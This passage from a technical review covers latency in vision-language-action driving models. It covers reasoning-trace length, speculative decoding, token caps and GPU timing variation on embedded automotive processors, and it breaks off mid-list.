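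Caching frames avoids repeated work. The model takes in the last four frames from each camera and moves forward one frame at a time, so three quarters of its images are the same as in the previous run. FlashDrive encodes only the new frame and reuses stored keys and values for the rest. The reuse is an approximation, because the model computed the stored values when the older frames had different neighbours. Without correction, the average error of a single trajectory rose from 1.72 to 2.04 metres. Retraining only the action expert on such caches brought the error back down to 1.73 metres. Retraining the language part instead raised it to 4.69 metres, which suggests that these shortcuts need careful testing.

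Speculative decoding speeds up decode by having a small, fast draft model guess the next several tokens. The large model then processes all the guesses in one pass and makes its own prediction at each position. The program compares the guesses with these predictions from left to right, accepts them until one fails, and replaces that one with the large model's token. Checking eight tokens takes little longer than generating one, because decode is memory-bound and all eight share a single fetch of the parameters. With the standard acceptance rule, the output follows the same probabilities as if the large model had generated every token itself.

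In FlashDrive, a two-layer draft model predicts blocks of eight tokens, of which an average of 5.6 are accepted. Alpamayo's traces average about 16 tokens and follow a fixed structure, so they are easy to predict, and three rounds are usually enough. Blocks of 16 had about eight accepted tokens but were no faster overall because drafting and checking took longer. Huang and colleagues used a similar method in LiteVLM and gained 3.8 tokens per round. These figures are averages, and a round in which every prediction is rejected yields one token and takes longer than ordinary decoding.

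At each denoising step, the action expert outputs a direction in which to move the noisy path. Li and colleagues found that this direction changes sharply at the beginning and end of the process but hardly at all in the middle, so FlashDrive computes four of the eight steps and reuses an earlier direction for the others.

**4-bit weights** reduce the data the processor must fetch for the language part. FlashDrive also rounds the intermediate values to 8 bits, which speeds up the arithmetic in prefill. The action expert stays at 16 bits because its numerical output is the most sensitive to rounding. The reduced precision saved 25 ms, far less than the other techniques, but it also helped cut memory use for six trajectories from 31.6 to 18.3 gigabytes.

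The full set of changes raised minADE, the error of the best of six trajectories, by 10%, from 0.767 to 0.844 metres, but lowered the error of a single trajectory from 1.705 to 1.573 metres. Li and colleagues suggest that the retraining made the trajectories less variable. That would explain both results, since less varied trajectories are better on average but less likely to include a very good one. The lower single-trajectory error may matter more, because a car drives only one trajectory.

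In closed-loop tests on 100 simulated clips, the collision rate fell from 19% to 15% and the off-road rate from 41% to 32%, but the rate of facing the wrong way for the lane rose from 45% to 51%. Li and colleagues conclude that the acceleration does not compromise safety. A difference of four collisions in 100 clips could easily be chance, so the test rules out a severe loss of safety but does not establish an improvement.

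An average run takes 0.151 seconds on a workstation card, which is within the 0.19-second budget. On Jetson Thor, the same techniques reduced the average from 3.77 to 0.94 seconds, which is still over the budget. If no run took longer than 0.94 seconds, the total reaction time would be about 2.1 seconds, and the car in the worked example could drive safely at up to about 50 km/h, compared with about 20 km/h for the original program. The real limits would be lower because these run times are averages and some runs take longer.

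### Where the 99 milliseconds came from

NVIDIA's figure of 99 ms for Alpamayo-R1 seems to contradict these measurements. Although the report's abstract connects this figure with road tests, the detailed timing comes from an RTX 6000 Pro Blackwell. Li and colleagues used the same type of card and measured 704 ms for the released Alpamayo 1, about seven times as long.

The stage times point to a much lighter configuration:

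| Stage | NVIDIA's 99 ms run | Alpamayo 1.5, original |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoding | 3.4 ms | 87 ms |
| Prefill | 16.5 ms | 165 ms |
| Decode, per token | 1.75 ms | 17.7 ms |
| Action, per denoising step | 1.75 ms | 24 ms |

NVIDIA's run finished decoding in 70 ms even though its trace was longer, at 40 tokens against about 15 in the other run. It used five denoising steps, compared with eight.

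*Alpamayo-R1* does not state the model size alongside the timing, but the roofline estimate narrows it down. A card with the RTX 5090's bandwidth can fetch 3.1 gigabytes in 1.75 ms. Even at 4 bits each, the 8.2 billion parameters in the language part of the released model would take up 4.1 gigabytes and need 2.3 ms to fetch. The released model therefore could not have generated tokens one at a time at 1.75 ms each. A half-billion-parameter model could, and most of the experiments in *Alpamayo-R1* used one, with two forward cameras instead of four. *Training Cars to Reason* gives the 99 ms alongside the parameter counts of the released 10-billion-parameter model, an easy and probably common mistake.

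NVIDIA also timed a version that outputs only a trajectory. It took 29 ms, so the reasoning trace accounts for 70% of the full model's total. A version that wrote out the trajectory as 127 tokens, with no action expert, took 312 ms. The report gives 100 ms as the typical requirement for autonomous driving. At 1.75 ms per token, a trace of 41 tokens would bring the full model's total above 100 ms.

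### Why size is a poor guide to speed

The smaller model in NVIDIA's test was faster. In *VLA-HWBench*, Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested how well parameter count predicts speed across different designs. They ran 18 open VLAs for robot arms on Jetson AGX Thor and on a computer with an AMD Ryzen AI Max+ PRO 395 processor. One model could produce actions in two ways, which made 19 configurations. Each received the same two camera images and instruction, ran on its standard software without optional optimizations, and was timed on up to 100 calls after 20 warm-up calls.

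Median latency across the models ranged from 77 ms to 6.3 seconds on Thor, an 82-fold difference, and the difference was 157-fold on the AMD computer. Parameter count explained 9% of the variance in log latency on Thor and 15% on the AMD computer. GR00T N1.7 has 3.1 billion parameters and VLA-0 has 3.8 billion, but VLA-0 was 53 times slower.

Xu and colleagues explain most of the gap by estimating the time for action generation as about N·t, where N is the number of sequential iterations and t is the time for each. VLA-0 writes its actions as decimal numbers, which takes 208 tokens at 30 ms each, or 6.2 seconds. GR00T needs only a few denoising steps of about 16 ms each. Action generation was the slowest stage in 14 of the 19 configurations on Thor. Most of the exceptions were models that produce all their actions in a single pass.

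The clearest evidence comes from models run in two modes with the same parameters. DeepThinkVLA took 2.4 seconds on Thor when it reasoned before acting and 0.14 seconds when Xu and colleagues suppressed the reasoning. They cautioned that the robot's performance in the faster mode would need its own test. AutoVLA, a driving model, shows a similar gap. *AutoMoT* (2026), which proposes a later VLA that updates its reasoning less often than its actions, lists AutoVLA at 1.07 seconds in fast mode and 10.5 seconds in slow mode.

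A larger model runs more slowly when everything else stays the same. VLA-Perf estimates that enlarging π0 from 2.7 to 16.7 billion parameters cuts its rate on Thor from 19 runs per second to 2.1. A smaller model such as Alpamayo 2 Edge can therefore shorten each iteration, but developers must limit the number of iterations separately.

Developers also have to watch the parts they did not optimize. Xu and colleagues tried specialised software and 4-bit weights on two of the models. GR00T's latency on Thor fell from 119 to 46 ms, but CPU preprocessing's share of the latency grew from 12% to 39%, making it the slowest stage. About a third of the preprocessing time went on waking idle CPU threads. A faster graphics processor or a smaller network would not have shortened this stage.

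Software changes can alter the results too. When Xu and colleagues compiled the robot model π0.5 twice with the same automatic tool, the two versions sometimes gave opposite commands to open or close the gripper on the same image. Repeated calls to a single version gave only slightly different outputs. A model that is recompiled for the vehicle after testing may therefore not behave as it did in the tests.

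Speeding up a model can also remove input that a planner would need. LiteVLM's shortcuts, including drafted tokens, reduced the time for a call on DRIVE Thor from 530 to 214 ms with almost no loss of accuracy, and 8-bit arithmetic reduced it to 163 ms with a small loss. Much of the saving came from a module that discards camera views that seem irrelevant to the question. This makes sense for a question about the car at the front left, but a planner has no such question to indicate which views matter, and the discarded view could be the one showing a cyclist. In the LiteVLM paper, Huang and colleagues warn that earlier methods for dropping visual tokens can lose distant pedestrians and traffic signs.

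### What a typical time leaves out

Nearly all the times given so far are means or medians. z-lab, the group behind FlashDrive, describes the Alpamayo 1 figures on its *Alpamayo R1 10B* download page as averages over 100 clips. Jeon and colleagues averaged 100 runs on one scene, and Huang and colleagues based their totals on the average number of tokens. Li and colleagues' table gives some indication of the variation behind such figures. Prefill appeared to take 23 ms, or 14%, longer with the faster launching, a difference they attribute to ordinary measurement variance.

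The next table shows some of Xu and colleagues' more detailed results on Thor. The range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of repeated calls with identical input. The last column gives the spread of median times across 24 different frames from one robot task, as a percentage of the overall median.

| Model | Parameters | How it produces actions | Median | 5th–95th percentile | Spread across frames |
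|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-VLA | 0.9 billion | Denoising | 77 ms | 76–79 ms | 3% |
| VLA-Adapter | 1.5 billion | Single pass | 93 ms | 73–102 ms | 25% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 7.7 billion | Single pass | 250 ms | 243–360 ms | 10% |
| π0.5 | 4.1 billion | Denoising | 405 ms | 392–426 ms | 2% |
| pi0-FAST | 3.5 billion | Token by token | 989 ms | 985–993 ms | 38% |
| DeepThinkVLA | 2.9 billion | Reasoning, then actions | 2,396 ms | 2,384–2,411 ms | 20% |
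| VLA-0 | 3.8 billion | Token by token | 6,293 ms | 6,244–6,310 ms | 12% |

With identical input, pi0-FAST's running time is nearly constant, with 90% of calls falling within 8 ms of one another. Across frames, its time varies by 38% because it generates different numbers of tokens for different scenes. Timing a single scene repeatedly would miss this variation. The largest spread was 122%, in the token-by-token version of MolmoAct2.

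OpenVLA-OFT does the same amount of work every time, yet its 95th-percentile latency on Thor is 44% above its median. On the AMD computer, its latency stayed between 492 and 498 ms, so the variation on Thor comes from the machine and its software, not the network's design.

Even the 95th-percentile latency leaves out the slowest 5% of calls, which is an average of one call every two seconds in a car that plans ten times a second.

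## Why variable-length output defeats a worst-case bound

A program's worst-case execution time is the longest it can take on given hardware, over all permitted inputs and hardware states. To calculate it, engineers need an upper limit on how many times each loop in the program repeats. A model that writes a reasoning trace contains a loop with no such limit of its own, because it keeps generating tokens until it produces an end-of-text marker.

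### Time as a number of steps

For an input x, the running time is roughly

T(x) = F(x) + N(x)·t,

where N is the number of tokens in the trace, t is the time to generate each one, and F is the time for prefill and everything else outside the loop. Developers can limit the amount of work in F in advance, since they choose the number of cameras, the image size and the number of denoising steps. They do not choose N. After every token, the network computes a probability for the end marker, and that probability depends on the images and on the text so far. In general, the only way to find N for a new scene is to run the model.

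Alpamayo 1's traces on DGX Spark ranged from 11 to 20 tokens. At the 11.2 ms per token that Li and colleagues reached with faster launching, generating the nine extra tokens takes 0.1 seconds, more than half of the 0.19-second budget in the worked example.

Chance also affects N. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1-10B (Vision-Language-Action)*, a guide to running the model on Thor, uses settings that draw each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so two runs on the same scene can differ in length. Always taking the most probable token does not remove all of this variation in practice. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding*, used this method when they sent the same chat prompts to a language model and changed only how many requests the processor handled at once. The average answer length ranged from 674 to 737 tokens. Graphics processors can add numbers in a different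 order from run to run, and the resulting rounding differences can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, which can change the rest of the answer. The standard deviation was larger than the average in every test, so a few answers must have been far longer than most. Driving traces vary much less in length than chat answers, but the generation method does not guarantee this.

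### What a token cap does

Capping the number of tokens bounds the loop, so the worst-case time is the longest possible F plus N_max times the longest possible t. NVIDIA's guide sets the cap at 128 tokens, about eight times the length of Alpamayo's average trace. Thor needs at least 60 ms per token to fetch the language part's 16-bit parameters, so a trace that reached the cap would take at least 7.7 seconds, which makes the bound useless for driving.

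A useful cap has to come from the deadline D:

N_max = (D − F)/t, rounded down.

With all of Li and colleagues' techniques except drafted tokens and 4-bit weights, F is about 119 ms on their workstation card. A budget of 190 ms then allows six tokens. An average trace has about 16, so a six-token cap would cut most traces short. Even six is optimistic, because the calculation uses average times where a worst-case bound needs maximums.

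The harm from cutting off the output depends on where the action appears. Alpamayo's action expert can still produce a trajectory from an unfinished trace, but the trace may end before it names the manoeuvre. A model that writes its trajectory as tokens after the reasoning may produce no trajectory at all. Developers could train the model to put the manoeuvre first, but it would then choose the manoeuvre before writing the reasoning meant to inform that choice.

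*Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to cap the number of tokens a robot-arm model generates and still get a complete action. The model encodes 0.4 seconds of movement as a variable number of tokens. Each token stands for a known number of coefficients, and the program can decode the sequence only if the coefficients add up to an exact total. Before the robot starts, the program builds a table of the totals it can reach with each number of remaining tokens. During generation, it blocks any token that would make the required total unreachable within the cap.

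On an RTX 4090 graphics card, a cap of 11 tokens kept generation to about 183 ms, and a cap of 20 kept it to about 302 ms. Each cap covered 99% of the action lengths in its dataset. The capped model completed about 96% of simulated tasks, and its success rate fell when Lee and colleagues kept the 11-token cap but removed the constraint. They call the result a strict latency bound. The limit on steps is strict because it follows from the table and holds for any image, but the times in milliseconds were measured on one card. The table also guarantees only that the program can decode the action, and the movement may still be bad. A reasoning trace has no comparable total that shows when it is complete.

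Caps also matter for security, because attackers can construct inputs that make a model write far more than usual. A cap limits generation to N_max steps, so the output still arrives on time if the deadline allows for the full cap, although the trace may be worthless. An estimate based on ordinary driving gives no such protection, because it holds only if nobody chose the input to break it.

### The worst case with drafted tokens

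Speculative decoding made FlashDrive's decode stage almost three times as fast on average, but that average does not bound the worst case. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) models the time for a round as the time for the large model's check plus the drafting time for each guess. The round takes that long no matter how many guesses the large model accepts. Since a round with no accepted guesses yields only one token, a trace of N tokens can take up to N rounds.

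In Li and colleagues' tests, a trace of about 16 tokens took an average of 2.9 rounds, with 5.6 tokens accepted per round. This took 58 ms, or about 20 ms per round. The table extends these averages to cases where fewer drafted tokens are accepted. Only the first and last rows are measurements.

| Tokens per round | Rounds | Decode time |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 (measured average) | 2.9 | 58 ms |
| 3 | 5.3 | 109 ms |
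| 2 | 8 | 163 ms |
| 1.5 | 10.7 | 217 ms |
| 1 (worst case) | 16 | 326 ms |
| No drafting (measured) | – | 171 ms |

Drafting is no longer faster than plain decoding when rounds yield fewer than about two tokens, and in the worst case it takes nearly twice as long. Before the switch to 4-bit weights, the 0.19-second budget leaves about 71 ms for decoding. In that time, drafting produces about 17 tokens on average but guarantees only three, while plain decoding produces six. A developer who has to prove that the model meets a deadline would therefore choose plain decoding, even though it is slower on average.

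Liu and colleagues found that acceptance varies markedly within an answer, between requests and between datasets. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* instead assumes that every guess has the same independent chance of acceptance. Under that assumption, an average of 5.6 tokens from blocks of eight implies a chance of about 90%, and the probability of the worst case, 16 failed rounds in a row, is around 10⁻¹⁶. But a draft model could easily do badly throughout a class of scenes that were rare in its training clips. If the chance of acceptance fell to 30% at an unusual construction site, rounds would yield about 1.4 tokens each and the trace would take about 230 ms, without exceptional bad luck.

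Drafting can still shorten the slowest observed calls. In a test on code-writing agents, *AgentSpec* (2026) reports a 99th-percentile latency up to 1.39 times lower than with plain decoding. This is good evidence that drafting does not always worsen tail latency when it improves the average, but a measured 99th percentile does not bound the worst case.

Developers could also limit the loss by having the program stop drafting for the rest of the trace after the third round that yields only one token. For 16 tokens, the worst case would then be three failed rounds and 13 plain steps, or about 200 ms instead of 326 ms.

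### Reasoning only when the scene is hard

Some models save time by reasoning only in scenes that seem to need it. This lowers the average running time but not the worst case. If AutoVLA used its 10.5-second slow mode in 10% of scenes and its 1.07-second fast mode in the rest, the average would be 2.0 seconds. Using the slow mode in only 2% of scenes would lower the average to 1.3 seconds, but the worst case would still be at least 10.5 seconds.

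A construction zone with workers near the lane probably needs more reasoning than an empty road, and it may also leave less time to react. An average over all scenes does not show this connection between a large N and a short D.

Under the stopping-distance formula, the possibility of entering slow mode sharply lowers the speed at which a car can travel. The calculation treats AutoVLA's times as maximums and allows two full runs for the reaction, as before. With 45 metres of sight and braking at 6 m/s², a car that always used fast mode could travel at up to 47 km/h. A car that might enter slow mode at any time would have to stay below 8 km/h, unless another component could stop it. To use the higher limit, the system must guarantee that a slow run never delays braking.

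### TimeBill

A system can try to predict N instead of limiting it in advance, but asking a language model for the running time works poorly. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave several models the details of a generation job, including the token cap but not the actual output length. Without examples, two open models underestimated the time by 90% and 99% on average. A simple statistical model fitted to 32 measured configurations did far better.

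Fan, Zou and Ma (2026), in *TimeBill*, built a more careful system for language models with a time budget. It works in four steps.

1. A language model with half a billion parameters reads the prompt and predicts the length of the answer that a 7-billion-parameter model will write. It chooses among 512 ranges, each 16 tokens wide, and the program takes the upper end of the chosen range. The average error was 42.7 tokens, compared with more than 105 for two earlier predictors.
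2. A formula converts lengths into time. Prefill takes an² + bn + c for a prompt of n tokens, and each decoding step takes pK + q, where K is the number of tokens in the key-value cache. Fan and colleagues fitted the five constants to measurements, with average errors of 1.2% for prefill and 1.7% for a decoding step.
3. The program multiplies the predicted length by a pessimism factor k, normally 5, and limits the result to the token cap. This gives a pessimistic length M.
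4. After prefill, the program discards part of the prompt's key-value cache to make the decoding steps faster. It discards the smallest share e for which the predicted time fits the budget D:

prefill + (M − 1)·[p·((1 − e)·n + (M − 2)/2) + q] ≤ D.

The length predictor can run alongside prefill, so its running time need not count. The program never discards more than 95% of the cache, because discarding more would make the answers too much worse. If discarding 95% is not enough to meet the time budget, the program runs the model anyway and may miss the budget.

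Fan and colleagues tested TimeBill with budgets of 5 to 10 seconds on an NVIDIA A40, a data-centre graphics card. They either stopped late jobs and scored them as empty answers, or let them finish and skipped the jobs that should have started in the meantime. TimeBill completed about as many jobs as a system that always discarded 95% of the cache, and its answers had the best average score of all the methods tested. With a 5-second budget and late jobs stopped, raising k from 1 to 5 improved both completion and quality. Above 5, quality fell because TimeBill discarded too much of the cache.

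These are good results for a system that can tolerate some misses, but the fourth step would help a driving model much less. Alpamayo 1's cache is so small next to the language part's parameters that discarding all of it would reduce the data fetched per token by less than 3%. Discarding it would also remove information the action expert needs for the trajectory.

Fan and colleagues call the time calculated from M a worst-case execution time, but it is a prediction. If the predictor expects 16 tokens, M is 80, but the model can still write 200 if the cap allows it. The time formula also underestimates many real steps, because it is a least-squares fit and passes through the middle of the measurements. A larger k makes an overrun less likely but can't rule one out until M reaches the cap.

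In one of their own tests, they plotted the predicted worst case against actual running times for answers capped at 64 tokens, and it was an effective upper bound. But the shortest length the predictor can return is 16 tokens, which the default k of five raises to 80, so with that setting the program would have used the cap of 64 as its length bound for every prompt, whatever the predictor returned.

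Developers could use a separate set of test drives to turn such a prediction into a statistical bound, for example that at most one run in 1,000 exceeds M. The bound would hold only while the car encounters scenes like those in the test drives. The predictor is itself a neural network, and an unusual scene could cause it to predict a short answer when the driving model produces a long one.

### Fixing the number of steps

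The more direct remedy is to fix the number of steps in advance, as trajectory generation often does already. NVIDIA's sample call for Alpamayo 2 Super sets the number of denoising steps to 10 but leaves the length of the reasoning trace variable. Models that produce all their actions in a single pass have no loop. Fixed-step generation and single-pass models each do the same amount of work for every scene, although the time it takes still varies with the hardware.

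*WAM-Diff2* (Zhu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to text. Its driving model generates tokens in blocks of up to 32. Each block starts blank. At each step, the network predicts every token in the block, keeps the predictions with the highest confidence and blanks out the rest to predict again. The number of steps per block is fixed, and quality levels off at about 8 to 16 steps.

Zhu and colleagues started from a 2-billion-parameter model that generated one token at a time. Converting it directly to generate 32-token blocks lowered its score on the NAVSIM planning benchmark from 88.1 to 84.1. They recovered the loss by widening the blocks in stages, with each version learning from the one before, and then training the final version to match an 8-billion-parameter model of the same type. The table compares the original and converted models.

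| Measure | One token at a time | Blocks of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Planning score (NAVSIM) | 88.1 | 87.4 |
| Driving questions (DriveBench) | 51.2 | 48.8 |
| Object detection (COCO) | 39.2 | 36.3 |
| Closed-loop routes completed (Bench2Drive) | 52.0% | 49.6% |
| Tokens per second, standard software | 44.5 | 124.8 |

The first three rows and the last come from a single model that handles several tasks. The Bench2Drive row comes from versions trained only for that test. The losses are small, but they appear in every row.

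Software improvements reduced the time per token further, from 22.7 ms in the original to 1.5 ms. The largest of these gains, a factor of 3.1, came from the same record-and-replay method that FlashDrive uses, which works well here because the number of steps and the size of the data never change. Zhu and colleagues measured these speeds and the driving scores on different hardware, so no single test shows the fastest version driving.

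At 1.5 ms per token, a block of 32 takes about 48 ms. But the blocks still follow one another, and a long answer needs more of them. With S steps per block, the time is

T = F + ⌈N/32⌉·S·t,

where t is now the time for one step and the brackets mean rounding up. The number of blocks still depends on N. For planning, WAM-Diff2 writes eight waypoints in a fixed format with no explanation, so the number of blocks should vary little. If the model also had to write a reasoning trace, developers would again need a cap, this time on blocks.

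Diffusion models that generate the whole answer as one block avoid this but need a length in advance. *Predict-then-Diffuse* (2026) predicts the length and retries with more space if the answer does not fit. Its safeguards reduced retries from 1.43% of answers to 0.1%, which at ten runs a second would still mean a retry about every 100 seconds. A driving system could instead fix the length and never retry. In one encouraging example from the paper, a diffusion model answered the same arithmetic question correctly with room for 24 tokens and then 64, giving a shorter answer in the smaller space rather than stopping mid-sentence.

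A model that runs a fixed number of steps uses the same amount of computation for a hard scene as for an easy one. If the hard scene needs more, the model will produce a poor trajectory on time, and checking only the deadline will not reveal the problem.

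## Why execution time on shared automotive processors is hard to bound

Even a model that always runs the same number of steps, such as OpenVLA-OFT on Jetson Thor, takes longer on some runs than on others, because the time for each step depends on the state of the hardware and on whatever else is using it. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing guarantees for inference of AI models in embedded systems*, call predictable inference a major challenge and list limited memory and the scheduling of several networks among the difficulties.

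### How engineers find a worst-case time

A useful bound has to be safe, meaning no run ever exceeds it, and tight, meaning it is not far above the slowest run that can occur. Engineers can look for one using static analysis, measurement or probabilistic methods.

Static analysis calculates the bound without running the program. It divides the program into blocks of instructions and finds the largest possible value of

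Σ nᵢ·tᵢ,

where nᵢ is the number of times block i runs and tᵢ is the longest that one pass through it can take. For a network with a fixed number of steps, the counts are easy to find, because the program runs the same layers in the same order for every image. The times are the hard part. They require a detailed model of the processor, including what its caches hold at each moment and how its memory controller orders competing requests. Wherever the model leaves something open, the analysis must assume the worst. For example, a read that might come from a fast cache has to count as a slow read from main memory.

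Few such models exist for graphics processors (GPUs). In *Towards the Certification of Hybrid Architectures*, Lesage, Boniol and colleagues (2024) name only two attempts, one supporting static analysis and the other a hybrid method that measures short stretches of code and combines the results by calculation. The paper also summarises aviation authorities' requirements for multi-core processors. Applicants for certification must identify every "interference channel", a property of the hardware that lets one program disturb another, and assess its effect. Unless they can show that the programs are properly separated, they must test all the software together in its final configuration. Makers of driving systems could use the same requirements.

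Engineers can estimate worst-case execution time without a model of the hardware by running the program many times on the real processor, taking the slowest run and usually adding a margin. The estimate covers only the conditions that occurred during the test, so engineers have to know enough about the hardware to provoke the conditions that slow the program most.

Probabilistic methods fit a curve to the slowest measured times and extend it to rarer events. Suppose 1% of runs take longer than 100 ms, and those runs exceed 100 ms by an average of 5 ms. If the tail falls off exponentially, the chance that a run takes longer than t milliseconds is

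0.01·exp(−(t − 100)/5).

The fitted curve reaches one in a billion at about 181 ms. In its simplest form, the calculation needs the same assumptions as the 3/n rule. It also assumes that the same mechanism causes the slow runs and the extremely slow ones. If a driver program occasionally stalls for a tenth of a second but never did so during the test, the curve does not reflect those stalls.

### Where the variation comes from

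**Scheduling.** A GPU runs a network as a sequence of small programs called kernels, which software places in queues. Kernels in the same queue run in order, but kernels from different queues or programs follow the unpublished rules that Yang and colleagues inferred from experiments. Lesage, Boniol and Pagetti (2024), in *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU*, measured the effect on the Jetson AGX Xavier, a board several generations older than Thor. A matrix-multiplication program took about 8 million clock cycles alone and 28 million when a second copy ran beside it. Running the copies one after the other would only have doubled the time, but the chip kept switching between them, and each switch can force the GPU to save its working data and reload its caches. With two copies of a drone-detection network, a few kernels took up to 1,200 times as long as the fastest run of the same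 kernel, although fewer than 0.5% took more than ten times as long.

A program also cannot interrupt a kernel after submitting it to the GPU, so urgent work may have to wait for unimportant work. Kang (2026), in *Edge-Inference Governors Need Memory-Clock State*, ran a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on a Jetson Orin NX while a vision network used the same GPU ten times a second. The median time per token rose only from 26.1 to 26.8 ms, but 31% of the tokens took 42 to 43 ms because they coincided with the vision network's use of the GPU. At that rate, a 16-token reasoning trace would take roughly 80 ms longer on average, over 40% of the 0.19-second budget in the worked example.

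On Jetson boards, the CPU and GPU share the same main memory. Decode is limited by memory bandwidth, so any other program that uses bandwidth slows it. Earlier experiments that Kang cites found that memory-heavy programs could slow GPU kernels up to threefold. The GPU's computing units also share a cache, so one program can push another's data out of it even if they run on different units.

**Clock rates.** Many processors lower their clock rates to save power, and the memory has its own clock. Kang tested a program that picks the lowest GPU clock rate expected to meet a deadline. The program relied on timings taken with the memory at 3,199 MHz, but the board's 15-watt mode fixes the memory at 2,133 MHz. An image classifier missed 25% to 28% of its deadlines, which ranged from 4.6 to 5.0 ms. After two new measurements at 2,133 MHz, the same classifier missed at most 0.9%. A developer who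 times a model in one power mode and ships it in another could make the same mistake.

With all clocks fixed and nothing else running, 99.99% of runs on the same boards took at most 10% longer than the median. But when run times vary this little, a small slowdown can push nearly every run past a tight deadline.

A GPU can miss deadlines under a light load because its clock may slow when it sits idle between bursts of work. In *Is Your AI Fast Enough to Run a Fusion Reactor?*, Chen, Byun and colleagues (2026) timed eleven small networks on the control computers of DIII-D, a research fusion reactor in San Diego. When they moved the fastest-running networks from the GPU to the CPU, the GPU was idle more often and its clock sometimes fell from 1,410 to 765 MHz. One of the larger networks then missed 112 of 36,000 deadlines, 104 of them at the low clock rate. It had missed none when all the networks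 shared the GPU, though some of the smaller networks had missed deadlines then. A stress test that keeps the processor busy would not have found this problem.

**Power and temperature.** A processor also lowers its clock speed to stay within its power and temperature limits. When Martín and colleagues ran two networks at once on a Jetson Orin Nano, the board approached its limit of about 20 watts, and the GPU clock repeatedly dropped to nearly half its maximum. Warming up doesn't slow the board until it reaches such a limit. In an hour-long test by Kang, the temperature changed by more than 13 °C, but the clock did not drop and the miss rate stayed between 0.79% and 0.90%.

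The operating system can delay GPU work by delaying the CPU program that starts it. In a test by Chen and colleagues, a control program ran a network on the GPU a thousand times a second while four other programs kept its CPU core busy. The control program missed 18,937 of 20,000 deadlines. With real-time priority, which stopped ordinary programs from delaying it, it missed none, and its slowest response took 0.26 ms.

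Priority does not remove every delay. In *GPU-resident Execution for Timing-predictable Sensor Processing Systems* (2026), Sinha, Choudhury and colleagues at NVIDIA reserved a whole CPU core for the program that launched the GPU work and ran file and memory tasks on the other cores. One small image classifier had a median time of 0.83 ms, but its fastest and slowest runs differed by as much as 98 ms. For four other classifiers, the difference was 1 to 2 ms. They explain that every launch still passes through NVIDIA's driver software, which offers no timing guarantee, and that memory and file activity on other cores can delay the driver calls.

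A real-time operating system would help, but Sinha and colleagues write that QNX is the only commercial one that supports NVIDIA's GPU software, and that it supports only a safety-certified subset of that software.

### Taking the CPU out of the loop

Sinha and colleagues propose keeping the entire cycle, from camera frame to output, on the GPU. At startup, the CPU reserves the memory, records the sequence of kernels and launches it once. The network card then places each new frame directly in GPU memory. A loop on the GPU checks for a new frame, runs the recorded kernels and writes the result to the output. The CPU supervises and can stop the loop, but does not take part in each cycle. FlashDrive also replays recorded kernels, but it does not move the whole cycle onto the GPU.

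The main test connected a 60-hertz camera to a display. The software corrected the raw image and converted its colours but did not run a neural network. In the comparison system, frames also went straight to GPU memory, but the CPU controlled each cycle. Jitter here is the slowest time minus the fastest.

| Measure | CPU controls each cycle | GPU-resident |
|---|---|---|
| Software processing, average | 0.96 ms | 0.30 ms |
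| Software processing, slowest | 2.60 ms | 0.31 ms |
| Software processing, jitter | 1.70 ms | 0.01 ms |
| Camera to display, average | 16.2 ms | 12.81 ms |
| Camera to display, slowest | 18.83 ms | 13.35 ms |
| Camera to display, jitter | 4.83 ms | 0.66 ms |

The five neural-network image classifiers had shown jitter of 1 to 98 ms under background load. In a separate test with the loop on the GPU, they varied by only 0.009 to 0.086 ms over 50,000 runs each. This is strong evidence that most of the variation in these tests came from the CPU side.

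The design also makes the worst case easier to write down. A frame that arrives just after a check waits until the loop returns to that check. This takes at most one full run of the kernels plus a small overhead, or the loop's sleep interval if that is longer. Sinha and colleagues measured overheads totaling about 0.013 ms per cycle. The longest time the kernels can take remains unknown.

That time still depends on contention inside the GPU. The design needs a fixed sequence of kernels, memory reserved in advance, locked clock rates and a fixed share of the computing units, but it does not control the shared cache or memory bandwidth. Sinha and colleagues ran several loops at once, each on its own computing units. The slowest times rose as the number of loops increased from one to five, then stayed within a factor of two up to 20 loops. With ten loops, the slowest run took 0.40 ms, compared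 with 1.85 ms when the CPU controlled the loops from ten reserved cores.

A car would be a harder setting than the camera test, which used a separate graphics card with its own memory. When the CPU and GPU share memory, CPU programs can still slow the loop by using its bandwidth. The five classifiers are also far smaller than a driving VLA. Sinha and colleagues mention robot action models such as GR00T as future work.

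### Dividing the GPU or taking turns

Another approach gives each program its own part of the GPU. Martín and colleagues tested this with image classifiers of up to about 300 million parameters. For each classifier, they found the highest rate at which it was never late in three batches of 1,000 runs. They then ran a second copy beside it, gradually raised the second copy's rate and counted how often the first was late.

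Giving each program half of the Orin Nano's eight computing units cut the highest safe rate for the classifier ConvNeXt-Large from 33 to 18 images a second, and still did not isolate the two programs, because the board's power limit slowed the clock for both. The larger Jetson AGX Orin has 16 units and a higher power limit. Late runs almost disappeared when its clock was fixed at 1.02 GHz and each program had four units. The results came close to those on the A100, a data-centre GPU that can also partition its memory. Even there, the largest classifiers were occasionally late at high rates.

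The good result on the AGX Orin may not hold for a large driving model, because the programs still share memory bandwidth, which limits the speed of decoding and often of action generation.

The opposite approach is a lock, which gives each program the whole GPU in turn. The COOK software intercepts every request to start a kernel or copy data and holds it until no other program is using the GPU. Lesage and colleagues tried three versions. The simplest failed to keep the programs' kernels apart, but the other two succeeded and reduced the worst kernel slowdown for the drone-detection network from 1,200 times to about 200 times.

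The lock cut the speed of two copies of the network running together by about half, from 49 runs a second each to 25 or 26 with the versions that worked. Even a copy running alone slowed from 113 runs a second to 84 at best. The lock also leaves the CPU's own memory traffic uncontrolled. A slowdown of 200 times is still far too large to build into a deadline, although it applied to rare individual kernels and not to whole runs of the network.

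### An accelerator with a timing analysis

Aromolo, Salamini and colleagues use an FPGA instead of a GPU in *Time-Predictable Acceleration of Deep Neural Networks on FPGA SoCs with Multi-Core DPUs*. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can configure after manufacture, and theirs holds three copies, or cores, of a neural-network processor from AMD. By default, each core runs networks in order of arrival and finishes one before starting the next, so an urgent network may have to wait for every other network assigned to the same core.

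They changed the design in several ways:

- Urgent networks go first.
- The software splits each network into pieces, so that an urgent network can start as soon as the current piece ends.
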